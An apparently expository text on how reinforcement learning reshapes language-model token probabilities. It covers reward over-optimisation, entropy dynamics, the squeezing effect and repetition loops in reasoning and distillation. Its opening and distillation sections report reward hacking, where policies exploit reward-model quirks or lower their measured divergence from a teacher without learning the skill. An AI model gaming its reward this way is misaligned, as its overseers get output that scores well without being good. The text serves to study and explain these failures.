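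The most heavily optimised policy with published samples was 250 nats from the starting model. Over a 48-token summary, that is about 5 nats per token, so a typical token was well over 100 times as probable as before training. Its summary of a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Seven other samples, about subjects as different as a broken fridge and a secretive girlfriend, follow nearly the same template. All eight contain three question marks followed by "negatively effecting", and most end in a misspelt plea for help.

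These summaries are less degenerate than GPT-2's adverbs. Stiennon and colleagues note that they still convey the rough gist of each post, and the template leaves room for details such as the fridge. The weak KL penalty may have helped preserve this content, and so may the reward. In separate tests, the team's reward models scored the original summary higher than a version with the people's roles reversed in more than 90 per cent of cases.

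The experiment supports premise 2 particularly well because the paper lists where the reward model's training data came from. Some of the summaries came from policies already optimised against earlier reward models, but none of those policies was more than 3.2 nats from its own starting model. When the policy was at 250 nats, the reward model was scoring text unlike anything in its training data.

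The reward model was also biased on ordinary text. When people improved a summary by shortening it, a larger reward model from the project scored the improved version higher only 62.6 per cent of the time, whereas human judges preferred it 76.4 per cent of the time.

Over-optimisation can also happen when the reward comes from a formula rather than a neural network. The researchers also sampled many summaries from a fixed model and selected the one with the highest ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary. As they sampled more summaries, quality peaked sooner than with the reward models, and at a substantially lower level.

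## How policy-gradient updates concentrate probability on particular tokens

Policy-gradient training changes the probabilities of individual tokens in many small steps, which can make a few tokens dominate long before the policy is near any optimum.

### The update for one sampled token

REINFORCE follows the gradient of the sampled token's log probability, scaled by the advantage. The effect is easiest to see if we treat the logits themselves as the parameters. If the policy samples token k, the softmax gives

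$$\ln p_k = z_k - \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The first term rises one for one with the sampled token's logit. The second term rises at a rate of p_i when any logit z_i rises, including the sampled token's own. The slope is therefore 1 − p_k for the sampled token and −p_i for each of the others. Multiplying by the advantage A and the step size η gives the change in each logit:

$$\Delta z_i = \eta A\,(\mathbb{1}[i=k] - p_i)$$

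Here 𝟙[i = k] is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for every other token. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) derives the same update for GRPO, with the probability ratio as an extra factor.

In the earlier "The sky is" example, "blue", "grey" and "green" had probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose the model samples "grey", the advantage is +1 and the step size is 0.5. The logits change by −0.33, +0.38 and −0.05, and the new probabilities are 0.518, 0.388 and 0.094. The probability of "green" rises slightly even though its logit falls, because the update lowers the logit of the most probable unsampled token, "blue", much further.

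The factor 1 − p_k also keeps the logit of a token the policy was almost certain to write from changing much. At a probability of 0.99, the logit changes by a hundredth of ηA. Training therefore acts mainly on positions where the policy spread its probability over several tokens.

### A small advantage, repeated

Now let all three tokens start at one third, and let "blue" earn a reward of 1.1 while the others earn 1.0. Assume that each batch is large enough for every token to appear in proportion to its probability, and that the advantages are GRPO's. In the first round "blue" has an advantage of +1.41 and the others −0.71. With a step size of 1, which is far larger than in real training, the probabilities develop like this:

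| Round | "blue" | "grey" | "green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.503 | 0.248 | 0.248 |
| 2 | 0.682 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| 3 | 0.812 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| 4 | 0.886 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| 5 | 0.926 | 0.037 | 0.037 |

After five rounds the policy writes "blue" more than nine times in ten, although "blue" earns only about a tenth more reward than the alternatives. The table would be identical if "blue" earned 1.001, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. Without that division, the policy would still concentrate on "blue", but more slowly. The first round would raise the probability of "blue" only from 0.333 to 0.341, and reaching 0.926 would take about 135 rounds.

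### When every token earns the same reward

With an exact baseline, equal rewards leave the policy unchanged. But suppose training uses no baseline and all three tokens earn a reward of 1. Each round samples one token and again takes a step of 1.

The probability of whichever token is drawn first rises from 0.333 to 0.576, and the other two fall to 0.212 each. Entropy drops from 1.10 nats to 0.98. In the second round, the policy has a 58 per cent chance of drawing the same token again, which would raise that token's probability to 0.720 and lower entropy to 0.79. If it draws a different token, entropy rises to 1.03. Averaged over the possible draws, entropy is 0.89 nats after two rounds and 0.82 after three.

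Each token's probability still averages one third across all possible runs, because the same rules apply to all three. In any single run, though, one token tends to become more probable than the others by chance.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this variance accumulation in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*. They prove that when a model trains on its own samples, all with equal rewards, expected entropy cannot rise, provided that entropy is a concave function of the parameters along every possible update. Concave means that equal and opposite moves lower entropy on average, as they do near its peak. With two tokens and the logits as parameters, this condition fails once the likelier token has a probability above about 0.82. The same noise can then raise average entropy slightly, so the theorem applies best when the policy does not strongly favour one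 token.

They tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, using school mathematics problems. Entropy trended downwards when every answer earned +1, and also when every answer earned −1. The second result is more surprising, because penalising a policy's most frequent outputs should spread out its probability. Steps in the −1 run raised entropy more often than they lowered it, but the decreases were large enough to outweigh the increases. In the three-token example, a reward of −1 also lowers entropy in the first round, from 1.10 to 1.02 nats. The language-model experiment used a single random seed, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how large it usually is.

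A good baseline should weaken the effect, since it reduces the noise in each update. In Huang and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, entropy fell less when they computed advantages instead of using the raw reward, and the training rewards ended up similar. But a baseline can't remove all the noise when a thousand tokens share one score.

### One score for the whole text

Since every token of an answer usually gets the same advantage, luck alone can make filler more or less probable. Take the earlier group of 16 answers, 4 of them right, with advantages of +0.75 for a right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. Suppose that the opening "Let me think" appears in 4 of the 16 and has nothing to do with whether the answer is right. The pushes on the phrase cancel if one right answer and three wrong ones contain it, which happens in 48 per cent of such groups. In 24 per cent, the phrase appears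 in two or more right answers and training raises its probability, and in 27 per cent it appears in none of them and training lowers it. As in the equal-reward case, these changes are noise, which here comes from luck in the rest of the answer.

These pushes average to zero over many groups, but the random drift they cause may not. Training steadily reinforces a phrase that tends to appear in successful answers, even if the phrase doesn't cause the success. If careful solutions tend to begin with "Let me think", training makes the phrase more likely along with the careful reasoning, and the model may keep writing it even when no reasoning follows.

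A quirk in a reward model also pushes probability steadily towards particular tokens. Suppose the model can write either "truly" or "really", and the reward model scores any text containing "truly" 0.2 points higher. People may have preferred slightly warmer answers in the comparisons, or the bonus may be an accident of training. If "truly" has a probability of p and the step size is 1, each sample widens the gap between the two logits by an average of 2 × p × (1 − p) × 0.2. The increase is 0.019 when "truly" has a probability of 5 per cent and 0.1 when it reaches 50 per cent. The more often the policy writes the word, the faster training reinforces it, until the alternative becomes rare. Differences in the quality of the rest of the text make individual updates noisy, but they don't counteract the drift.

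GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make this worse. Once the answers to a prompt are about equally good, their scores may differ mainly in how many such bonuses they receive, and the division scales these tiny differences up to full-sized advantages. A similar effect may have produced the stock phrases in the over-optimised Reddit summaries, though nobody traced them to particular updates.

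So far we have assumed that the logits can move independently. In a real network the same weights produce the logits at every position of every text, so an update to one token also affects similar contexts. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) began by showing this with handwritten digits. A small network trained to recognise them gave extra probability to 9 when shown a 4, because the two look alike. They then fine-tuned language models on example answers and found that a model became more likely to answer one training question with the answer to another. Similarly, an update that favours a word on one prompt can make it more likely on prompts where it was never rewarded.

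### When an update raises or lowers entropy

Raising one token's probability does not always make the policy more certain. When the policy samples "grey" in the example and training rewards it, entropy rises from 0.83 to 0.93 nats, because "grey" catches up with "blue". Wang and colleagues give a formula for the change, which is accurate for small steps:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta A\left(S_k - \sum_i p_i S_i\right), \qquad S_i = p_i\,(H + \ln p_i)$$

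S_i is positive when a token's probability exceeds e^(−H). This is the probability each token would have if the policy were choosing among equally likely tokens with the same overall entropy. In the example it is 0.435. The values of S are 0.283 for "blue", −0.141 for "grey" and −0.142 for "green", and their average, weighted by probability, is 0.141. That average is the baseline in the formula. Only "blue" is above it, so rewarding "blue" lowers entropy and rewarding either of the others raises it. Penalties have the opposite effects:

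| Sampled token | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Likely (S above the baseline) | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Unlikely (S below the baseline) | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) identified the same four cases in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*. They tested each case separately on tokens with probabilities above 0.7 or below 0.3, and entropy changed as predicted. Wang and colleagues ran a coarser test on Qwen2.5 models, sorting tokens only by the sign of S. Entropy fell when they kept only the updates to likely tokens in well-rewarded answers, and rose when they kept only the updates to unlikely ones. The results were reversed for badly rewarded answers.

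The formula alone does not explain why entropy usually falls during training. If advantages were unrelated to which token the policy sampled, the increases and decreases in entropy would cancel on average. Variance accumulation comes from the smaller, second-order terms that the formula omits, so its effect becomes significant only after many steps.

The advantages themselves have a stronger effect. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to whole answers in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, and drop the assumption that the logits are free parameters. They too find that when an answer's probability is above a baseline, a positive advantage lowers entropy and a negative one raises it. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base, the probabilities of sampled answers were well above that baseline on average, whether the method rewarded good answers,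 penalised bad ones or did both.

This leads to a simple prediction. Methods that only reward good answers should lower entropy, and methods that only penalise bad answers should raise it. GRPO does both, and its advantages average zero within each group, so one might expect entropy to stay level. It falls because the model was consistently more confident in its better answers than in its worse ones. Confidence amplifies the effect of an update on entropy, so the rewards outweigh the penalties. On this account, falling entropy is partly a by-product of a model that already knows which of its answers are good. (Clipping also affects entropy, since it removes some of these updates.)

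### Where a penalised token's probability goes

The other tokens don't share a penalised token's lost probability equally, and some of them may lose probability as well. Here is what happens in the example if training penalises each token in turn, with an advantage of −1 and a step size of 0.5:

| Penalised token | "blue" | "grey" | "green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| "grey" | 0.780 | 0.141 | 0.079 |
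| "green" | 0.735 | 0.219 | 0.045 |
| "blue" | 0.603 | 0.296 | 0.101 |

Penalising "grey" also lowers the probability of "green", and "blue" gains more probability than "grey" loses. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple softmax classifier that the most likely token other than the penalised one always gains probability, and they find that unlikely tokens tend to become even less likely.

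The effect is strongest when the penalised token was already unlikely. "Blue" gains 1.1 percentage points for every point that "grey" loses when penalised, but 1.6 for every point that "green" loses when penalised, because "grey" then loses probability too.

A small calculation from the update formula shows where the line falls. If training penalises token k, another token j gains probability only if

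$$p_j + p_k > \sum_i p_i^2$$

The right-hand side is the chance that two independent draws from the policy give the same token, which is 0.51 in the example. This chance is high when the policy is already confident. If the penalised token is rare, only the most probable token is likely to exceed the threshold, and the probabilities of nearly all other tokens fall.

Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer and lowers that of a rejected one without sampling new answers from the model. Nearly all the answers they tracked became less probable, sometimes including the preferred ones. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred answers. The total log probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes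 through the data. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and the researchers suggest that this growing concentration may be why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

They also tried training the model on both the rejected and the preferred answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers would no longer be improbable when the penalties began. This weakened the squeezing. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers won 69 per cent of comparisons against the ordinary model's when ChatGPT was the judge, and 60 per cent when Claude was. This supports the explanation well, because without it there would be little reason to expect that training a model to produce bad answers would improve it.

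It is less clear how far this applies to PPO and GRPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that GRPO also uses negative gradients. However, DPO's rejected answers often come from people or another model, so the model being trained may give them very low probability. PPO and GRPO penalise text that the sampling policy has just generated, so very rare tokens seldom receive a penalty. When one does, the squeeze adds to the concentration that rewards already cause.

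Penalties on likely tokens have the opposite effect. If the penalised token is the policy's most likely one, its probability alone exceeds the threshold, so every other token in the vocabulary gains probability, including nonsensical ones. Chen and colleagues warn that penalties can raise the probability of inaccurate tokens in this way, and that penalising high-probability tokens is the main danger because it shifts the distribution most.

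Such penalties are common, since a wrong answer consists mostly of ordinary, likely tokens. An update changes a sampled token's logit by 1 − p_k times the advantage and step size, where p_k is the token's probability. Rewards therefore move the logit less as the token's probability approaches 1, while penalties move it more as the token becomes rarer, although the policy then samples it less often. Normally, rewards for the same tokens in right answers offset the penalties. When Wang and colleagues removed the updates that reward likely tokens, entropy rose uncontrollably.

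A policy can therefore degenerate by becoming too concentrated or too spread out. If rewards for likely tokens and penalties for unlikely ones dominate, probability concentrates on a few continuations, which makes repetition more likely. If penalties on likely tokens dominate, some probability moves to the tens of thousands of tokens that make no sense at that point. Each may remain improbable, but the policy has many chances to sample one over a long text.

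### Recurring entropy spikes in agents

Entropy can also rise and fall repeatedly in a single run. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) observed this in agents, which are language models that carry out a task over several turns by using tools or acting in an environment. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on household chores in a text-based world and purchases in a simulated online shop. They used GRPO and GIGPO, a variant designed for agents.

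Entropy fell at first, while the models learned the required format for actions. It then rose sharply, fell, and rose again, often while the reward stagnated or declined.

The proposed explanation is that all texts share the model's weights, so an update on one attempt also affects similar ones. Once a model has mastered the format, its successful and unsuccessful attempts look much alike and have similar internal representations, so penalising a failed attempt also lowers the probability of successful ones. If this effect is strong enough, the average log probability of the whole group falls. Valid attempts hold much of the policy's probability at this stage, so their decline flattens the distribution and raises entropy. The policy then samples more varied attempts, with less similar representations, and training can reinforce the successful ones again. As the policy converges on them, its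 attempts become similar again and the cycle repeats.

Measurements around one spike fit this account. Just before the spike, gradients from failed attempts aligned more closely with those of the rest of the group than gradients from successful attempts did. Afterwards, this pattern had weakened and partly reversed.

Li, Im and Li collected 1,024 attempts at different points in training and measured the share of sentences that recurred within the same response. They also counted how often an agent in the shop selected product attributes that did not appear on the page. Both figures rose markedly during the spikes, so high entropy brought repetition as well as nonsense. A flatter policy is more likely to produce poor patterns of every sort, and once a text begins to repeat itself, further repetition becomes more likely.

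In several runs, bad habits that appeared during entropy spikes remained after entropy had fallen. An agent that repeats sentences may still buy the right product, and because of the credit-assignment problem, the reward then reinforces the repetition along with the purchase. Some of these habits became more frequent as the policy concentrated on such flawed successes.

The researchers then added a second training objective, called SEAL, which teaches the model to represent successful and failed attempts differently. They had GPT-4 score the agents' output for degeneration from 0 (clean and coherent) to 10 (almost pure garbage or looping), with 5 meaning enough nonsense or repetition to make the output less useful. In the shopping task, SEAL generally lowered these scores for both the Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, and the Llama model, with 3 billion. It also reduced sentence duplication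 and made the entropy spikes smaller.

The effect on task success was less consistent. When the smallest Llama model was trained with ordinary GRPO, a spike preceded a collapse in reward, and the model ended up making no successful purchases. With SEAL it succeeded 80 per cent of the time, but this compares single runs. Averaged over three runs, SEAL raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's success rate from 67 to 77 per cent, but the Qwen model's only from 77.0 to 77.7, which is within the variation between runs. The improvement in the text is better evidence for the proposed mechanism than the success rates, but it could also have other causes, because adding an objective changes the model in more than one way. All of these runs included a weak KL penalty, which did not prevent the spikes.

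## Why repetition reinforces itself

Language models can fall into loops without any reinforcement learning, because they acquire a tendency to repeat in pretraining. Each time a model repeats a phrase, another repetition becomes more probable, so a loop that begins by chance tends to continue. A reward can strengthen this tendency, and in one training method the reward directly favours repetition.

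### What early experiments found

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, gave GPT-2 the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. When they used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of candidate texts (here 32) and extends the most probable ones, the continuation soon repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. When they sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities, they got incoherent text about "Bolivian Cavalleros". They attributed this to tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up often enough to make a text incoherent.

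"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" found that a phrase became more probable each time it was repeated. This held for the vast majority of phrases tested, including random ones.

Their remedy for both faults was nucleus sampling, now usually called top-p. At each position, the software keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold p, such as 0.9, and discards the rest. Later work showed that this can remove the only tokens that would end a loop.

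Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the effect in more detail. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles and fed it sentences repeated 100 times in a row. This let them compare, for example, the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". A single earlier copy of the sentence made more than 90 per cent of its tokens more probable. The average probability kept rising with further copies and then levelled off.

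The probability of a repeated sentence rose faster and reached a higher level when the sentence was more probable to begin with. Reward training makes favoured phrases more probable, so it may also make them more likely to loop. Repeating strings of random words made them more probable too, so a model can loop on gibberish.

People rarely write the same sentence twice in a row. Xu and colleagues found a rate of 0.02 per cent in their Wikipedia data. But shorter repetitions, such as names and set phrases, are common in good writing, and Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, attributed looping to these shorter repetitions. They sorted five collections of text by the share of word pairs that repeat an earlier pair, divided each collection into six portions, and trained a GPT-2 model on each portion. Models trained on more repetitive portions wrote more repetitive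 text, and their output was more than ten times as repetitive as their training data. In a second experiment, they randomly hid repeated phrases from the model's attention during training, and its output became much less repetitive.

### Induction heads

Repetition reinforces itself partly through attention heads, the components that let a model use earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a circuit of two heads in different layers that copies patterns. If the text contains token A followed by token B, and A then appears again, the circuit makes B more probable. The first head records, at each position, which token came just before. At the new A, the second head uses this information to locate the B that followed the earlier A and raises B's probability.

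This circuit works on any sequence, even one that never occurred in the training data, which explains why random words can loop. The circuit is also useful, because a model needs to copy when it reuses a character's name or carries an expression from one line of algebra to the next.

Experiments that disable parts of a model confirm that induction heads contribute to repetition. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested models on inputs that contained repeating patterns. Disabling the strongest 3 per cent of induction heads reduced the models' recall on these patterns by 50 to 77 per cent. Disabling "repetition neurons", which become active when text repeats, reduced it by 40 to 68 per cent, and disabling both reduced it by more than 90 per cent. The paper suggests that the heads detect repetition and the neurons then enforce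 it. However, *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found the two in similar layers in Gemma-2B but not in Pythia or Llama models, so this explanation may not apply to all models.

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, found that copying doesn't explain how every loop begins. They gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of 16,000 ordinary sentences and always chose the most probable next token (greedy decoding). The output became repetitive in 82 per cent of cases. They then compared these spontaneous loops with loops they induced by showing the model the same phrase twice.

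In the induced loops, the model's confidence was low at first and became high after about two copies. In the spontaneous loops, its confidence was high from the start, and many attention heads each contributed a little to the repetition. Two heads that were active in the induced loops also became active in the spontaneous ones, but only once the text contained two copies. Something other than copying therefore seems to start the spontaneous loops, and copying then keeps them going.

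### When a loop locks

In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (October 2026), Chen and Wang examined how hard it is to leave a loop. They repeated sentences up to 200 times in the input of eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and recorded the log-odds of the token that would continue the loop. The log-odds rose steeply over the first few repeats, and most then kept rising slowly. After 200 repeats, the median ranged from 6 in Llama-3.2-3B to 18 in Gemma-2-9B. At log-odds of 6, all other tokens together have a probability of about 1 in 400, and at 18, about 1 in 66 million.

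As long as a text stays in a loop, every next token is known in advance, so the probability of staying in it is a simple product. If Q_j is the probability of completing one more copy when the text already contains j copies, the probability that a loop with k copies continues for at least m more is

$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ more copies}) = \prod_{j=k}^{k+m-1} Q_j$$

Suppose the loop repeats a ten-token phrase and each token has a probability of 0.99. The chance of completing one more copy is 90 per cent, and the chance of completing 50 more is 0.7 per cent. If each token has a probability of 0.999, the chance of completing 50 more is 61 per cent.

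With top-p sampling at 0.9, both chances become 100 per cent, because the software discards every alternative once the loop token alone has a probability of at least 0.9. Chen and Wang call a loop locked when this happens at every position in the phrase. A single position below 0.9 can still let the model leave the loop, so loops lock later than the median token's probability would suggest. Half of the sentences had locked after 5 repeats in the quickest model and after 71 in the slowest. At the end of the test, 71 to 100 per cent of the repeated passages were still locked, depending on the model.

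A model sampling from the full distribution can always leave a loop, because the softmax gives every token some probability, but leaving may take a long time. After 200 repeats, the median chance of leaving the loop during the next repeat was about 10 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B and 0.016 per cent in Qwen3-8B. At Qwen3-8B's rate, a loop would last for another 6,000 repeats or so, far beyond any normal length limit.

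Chen and Wang also let models write freely, with a limit of 3,000 tokens, in response to requests for tables, lists and other structured output. The table shows how many of 360 responses looped until they reached the limit:

| Sampling method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' recommended settings (temperature 0.6, with top-p) | 59 | 54 |
| Temperature 0.6, full distribution | 53 | 40 |
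| Temperature 1, full distribution | 24 | 0 |

Removing top-p made a modest difference, and raising the temperature made a larger one. Reinforcement learning, as in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run, often samples at a temperature of 1, which makes endless loops less likely during training. But updates that make the policy more certain have much the same effect as lowering the temperature. If an update adds 1 to a loop token's logit and leaves the others unchanged, the token's log-odds rise by 1. A token with a probability of 0.80 would then rise to 0.92, past the locking threshold of top-p 0.9. Developers may see loops only when users run the trained model with top-p.

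### Why reasoning models loop

Reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer, are especially prone to looping. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. Some were distilled models, which had learned from solutions written by a larger model. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same run of 30 words or symbols at least 20 times. All nine models looped under greedy decoding.

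| Model | Responses that looped under greedy decoding |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of the OpenThinker3 models | 4% |

A student model that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning. Most models also looped more often on hard problems than on easy ones; for the smaller OpenThinker3 model, the rates were 51 and 13 per cent.

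They offer a simple explanation for the effect of difficulty. Suppose a teacher makes progress on a proof 70 per cent of the time and restates a known fact the other 30 per cent. The student has learned to restate the fact, but has not learned which of five possible next steps is right, so it spreads the 70 per cent evenly over all five and each gets 14 per cent. Restating the fact, at 30 per cent, is then the most probable single choice, and greedy decoding selects it every time.

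The researchers reproduced this with a small model trained to navigate a graph. A route led from the start to a junction with five branches, one of which ended at the goal. In the training examples, the walker moved towards the goal with a probability of 0.7 at each step and otherwise jumped back to the start. The model never learned to recognise the right branch. Under greedy decoding, it often went back and forth between the start and the junction, and it reached the goal in only 5.5 per cent of trials, whereas guessing a branch would have succeeded in 20 per cent.

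A higher temperature stopped most of these loops, but the model still had not learned which branch was right. In a version whose training examples also included wrong branches, the model's routes at a temperature of 1 were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's.

Looping can also arise when all the choices are easy. In another version, each branch in the examples was picked at random from the five. The model learned nearly equal probabilities, but the small differences between them persisted from one visit to the next, so greedy decoding kept returning to the same branches.

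Pipis and colleagues also demonstrated self-reinforcement on the graph. They replaced one training example in a thousand with a walk that only went back and forth between the start and the junction. This hardly affected the model's choices early in a walk, but once the model had made a few round trips, its probability of making another rose towards 1.

Bayes' rule shows why so few examples are enough. An ordinary walk makes a round trip with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while a looping walk always makes one. After five round trips in a row, the chance that the walk is one of the rare looping ones is 71 per cent, and after six it is 92 per cent. A model that predicts its training data well should therefore assign a high probability to the loop continuing. The same applies to ordinary text, since a sentence that has already appeared five times in a row will probably appear again.

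Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Circular Reasoning* that models start to loop when their reasoning reaches an impasse, and that they repeat ideas before they repeat text. Pipis and colleagues describe an example in which OpenThinker3 had to pair up twelve letters, sort each pair alphabetically and work out a probability. It explained in several ways that each pair is in alphabetical order, then repeated one sentence indefinitely.

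### A reward that favours repetition

On-policy distillation trains a student model on its own texts, with a teacher model scoring every token. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) formulates it as policy optimisation with a reward that comes from the teacher, so it is closely related to the methods described so far. The advantage of a token is

$$A_t = \ln \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

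where π_T is the teacher's probability and π the student's. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.6, the advantage is +0.41 and training makes the token more probable. If the figures are reversed, the advantage is −0.41.

Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, used this method to train models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They tried three combinations of student and teacher, and all three broke down in the same way. At first, accuracy improved and almost no responses were repetitive. Then, within about 30 training steps, nearly all responses began to run to the length limit. The share with highly repetitive endings jumped from near zero to between 30 and 60 per cent, and accuracy on held-out problems fell sharply. (The researchers counted an ending as repetitive if standard compression software could shrink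 its last 10,000 characters more than tenfold.)

Throughout training, the reward gave repetitive tokens larger advantages than ordinary ones, but at first they were too rare to have much influence. After the collapse they made up about 30 per cent of all tokens, and their average advantage was four to nine times that of ordinary tokens. If it is six times as large and both averages are positive, repetitive tokens contribute about 6 per cent of the total advantage when they make up 1 per cent of the text, and 72 per cent when they make up 30 per cent. Updates then mainly teach the student to repeat itself, so its next batch contains more repetition.

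When the jump occurred, both models assigned higher probability to each next token, because both tend to continue repeated text. The teacher's probabilities rose more than the student's, which produced these advantages and trained the student to repeat itself even more.

The collapse occurred even though Luo and colleagues kept GRPO's clipped objective. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach a ratio of 1.2, because its probability would have to rise to 1.08, above the maximum of 1.

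They then added a KL penalty and mixed complete, correct solutions into the training data. For one pair of models, the penalty alone raised average accuracy from 28.0 to 29.7 per cent, and the two measures together raised it to 35.7 per cent. With both measures, repetition stayed near zero throughout training for one pair and rose only slightly towards the end for another.

Other teams have seen similar failures. *SWE-OPD* (2026) reports that GLM-4.5-Air became severely repetitive while being trained through distillation to write software, even as its training loss fell. In *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model's entropy rose sharply and then collapsed to near zero. The paper calls this reward hacking because the student reduced its measured divergence from the teacher without learning to reason like the teacher.

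A rival explanation for the growing length is that a student and its teacher may use different tokens to mark the end of a text, as *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) points out. The teacher then gives the student's end token a low probability, and training can teach the student never to stop. The longer the student writes, the more chances it has to fall into a loop. *SimpleOPD* (2026) reports rising length and repetition in two further models. Its remedies address both explanations by leaving special tokens out of the scoring and adding a KL penalty. The end-token problem may explain part of the jump in length in some runs, but it does not explain why repetitive tokens had larger advantages before the jump.

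### Likelihood as a reward, and judges that ignore repetition

Although Luo and colleagues regard their mechanism as specific to on-policy distillation, the underlying problem should affect any reward that rises with the probability another language model gives a text, because that model also tends to continue loops. Suppose the reward is the natural logarithm of the text's probability under a fixed model. A text of 100 varied tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, scores −120. If the text instead repeats its first ten tokens nine more times, and each repeated token has a probability of 0.99, it scores −13.

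On-policy distillation weakens this incentive by subtracting the student's own log probability. Repetition earns a positive advantage only while the teacher gives the next token a higher probability than the student does. The KL penalty has a related weakness. The reference model may give the start of a loop a low probability, which makes the penalty large, but once the loop is under way, the reference model also gives further repetition a high probability, so the penalty for continuing is small.

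Most reward models and judges do not score texts by their probability. If they penalise repetition, training will discourage it. But if repetition does not affect their scores, the reward does not counteract the model's existing tendency to repeat itself. This may be why repetition rose by 18 per cent when Motwani and colleagues trained a story-writing model on a fixed rubric, although they did not test whether their judge detected repetition.

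A checker that requires a correct answer penalises a loop that runs to the length limit, because the model never gives an answer. But the logit update includes the factor 1 − p, so training hardly changes the logit of a token that the policy was almost certain to write. The penalty therefore has far more effect per token on the start of the loop than on its later repeats. It can teach a model to avoid entering loops, but is much less effective at teaching it to leave them.

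### Are loops only a decoding fault?

There is good evidence that loops and incoherence depend partly on decoding, the way software picks tokens from the model's probabilities. Holtzman and colleagues got either one from the same GPT-2 model by changing only the decoding method, and Pipis and colleagues' reasoning models largely stopped looping at higher temperatures. These results don't show that training has little to do with the problem.

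But some models loop more than others even when the decoding is the same. Under greedy decoding, the smaller OpenThinker3 model looped more than seven times as often as its teacher. Pipis and colleagues took one of the smaller model's looping solutions, cut it off just before the final loop began, and had both models continue from there. The smaller model looped in all five attempts and the teacher in none.

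Newer models also get stuck in loops. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 models for long factual lists. The smallest model looped in seven of eight attempts to list the 88 constellations. In one case it gave 47 mostly correct names and then wrote "Volans" 41 times. The loops persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt and under most changes to the sampling settings. Editing a few of the models' internal components reduced the number of looping responses on new prompts and random seeds from 46 to 12 out of 384. In one of the four models, however, the chosen edits were indistinguishable from random ones.

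Decoding fixes also have side effects. A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared, but good text has to reuse many of them. With a high penalty, one Gemma 4 model replaced a standard Rust command it had already used with a nonexistent one. Chen and Wang tested DRY, a popular penalty that grows with the length of the repeated passage. It reduced looping but lowered accuracy on mathematics tests by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because derivations reuse the same expressions.

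Other experiments suggest that the training data affects repetition. Li and colleagues found that 48 per cent of the word pairs in Llama 2's output were repeated. The share was 15 per cent after fine-tuning on a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, and 54 per cent after fine-tuning on a more repetitive set made from Wikipedia. Xu and colleagues used artificial examples to train their model to give a sentence a lower probability each time it was repeated. The model looped less without becoming worse at predicting ordinary text.

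The best evidence that a reward can cause loops comes from Luo and colleagues' runs. They sampled the training texts at a temperature of 1 throughout and never changed the teacher, yet the share of highly repetitive responses rose from almost nothing to between 30 and 60 per cent. Decoding can't explain the rise, and neither can pretraining data alone, because the same students started with very few loops.

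Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. Pipis and colleagues compared Phi-4-reasoning with a version that had received a small amount of additional reinforcement learning. Under greedy decoding, Phi-4-reasoning looped in 43 per cent of responses and the version with additional training looped in 45 per cent. Many of these loops began after the model had found the answer, and consisted of repeated statements that it was about to present the answer.

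## How ratio clipping works and what it is meant to prevent

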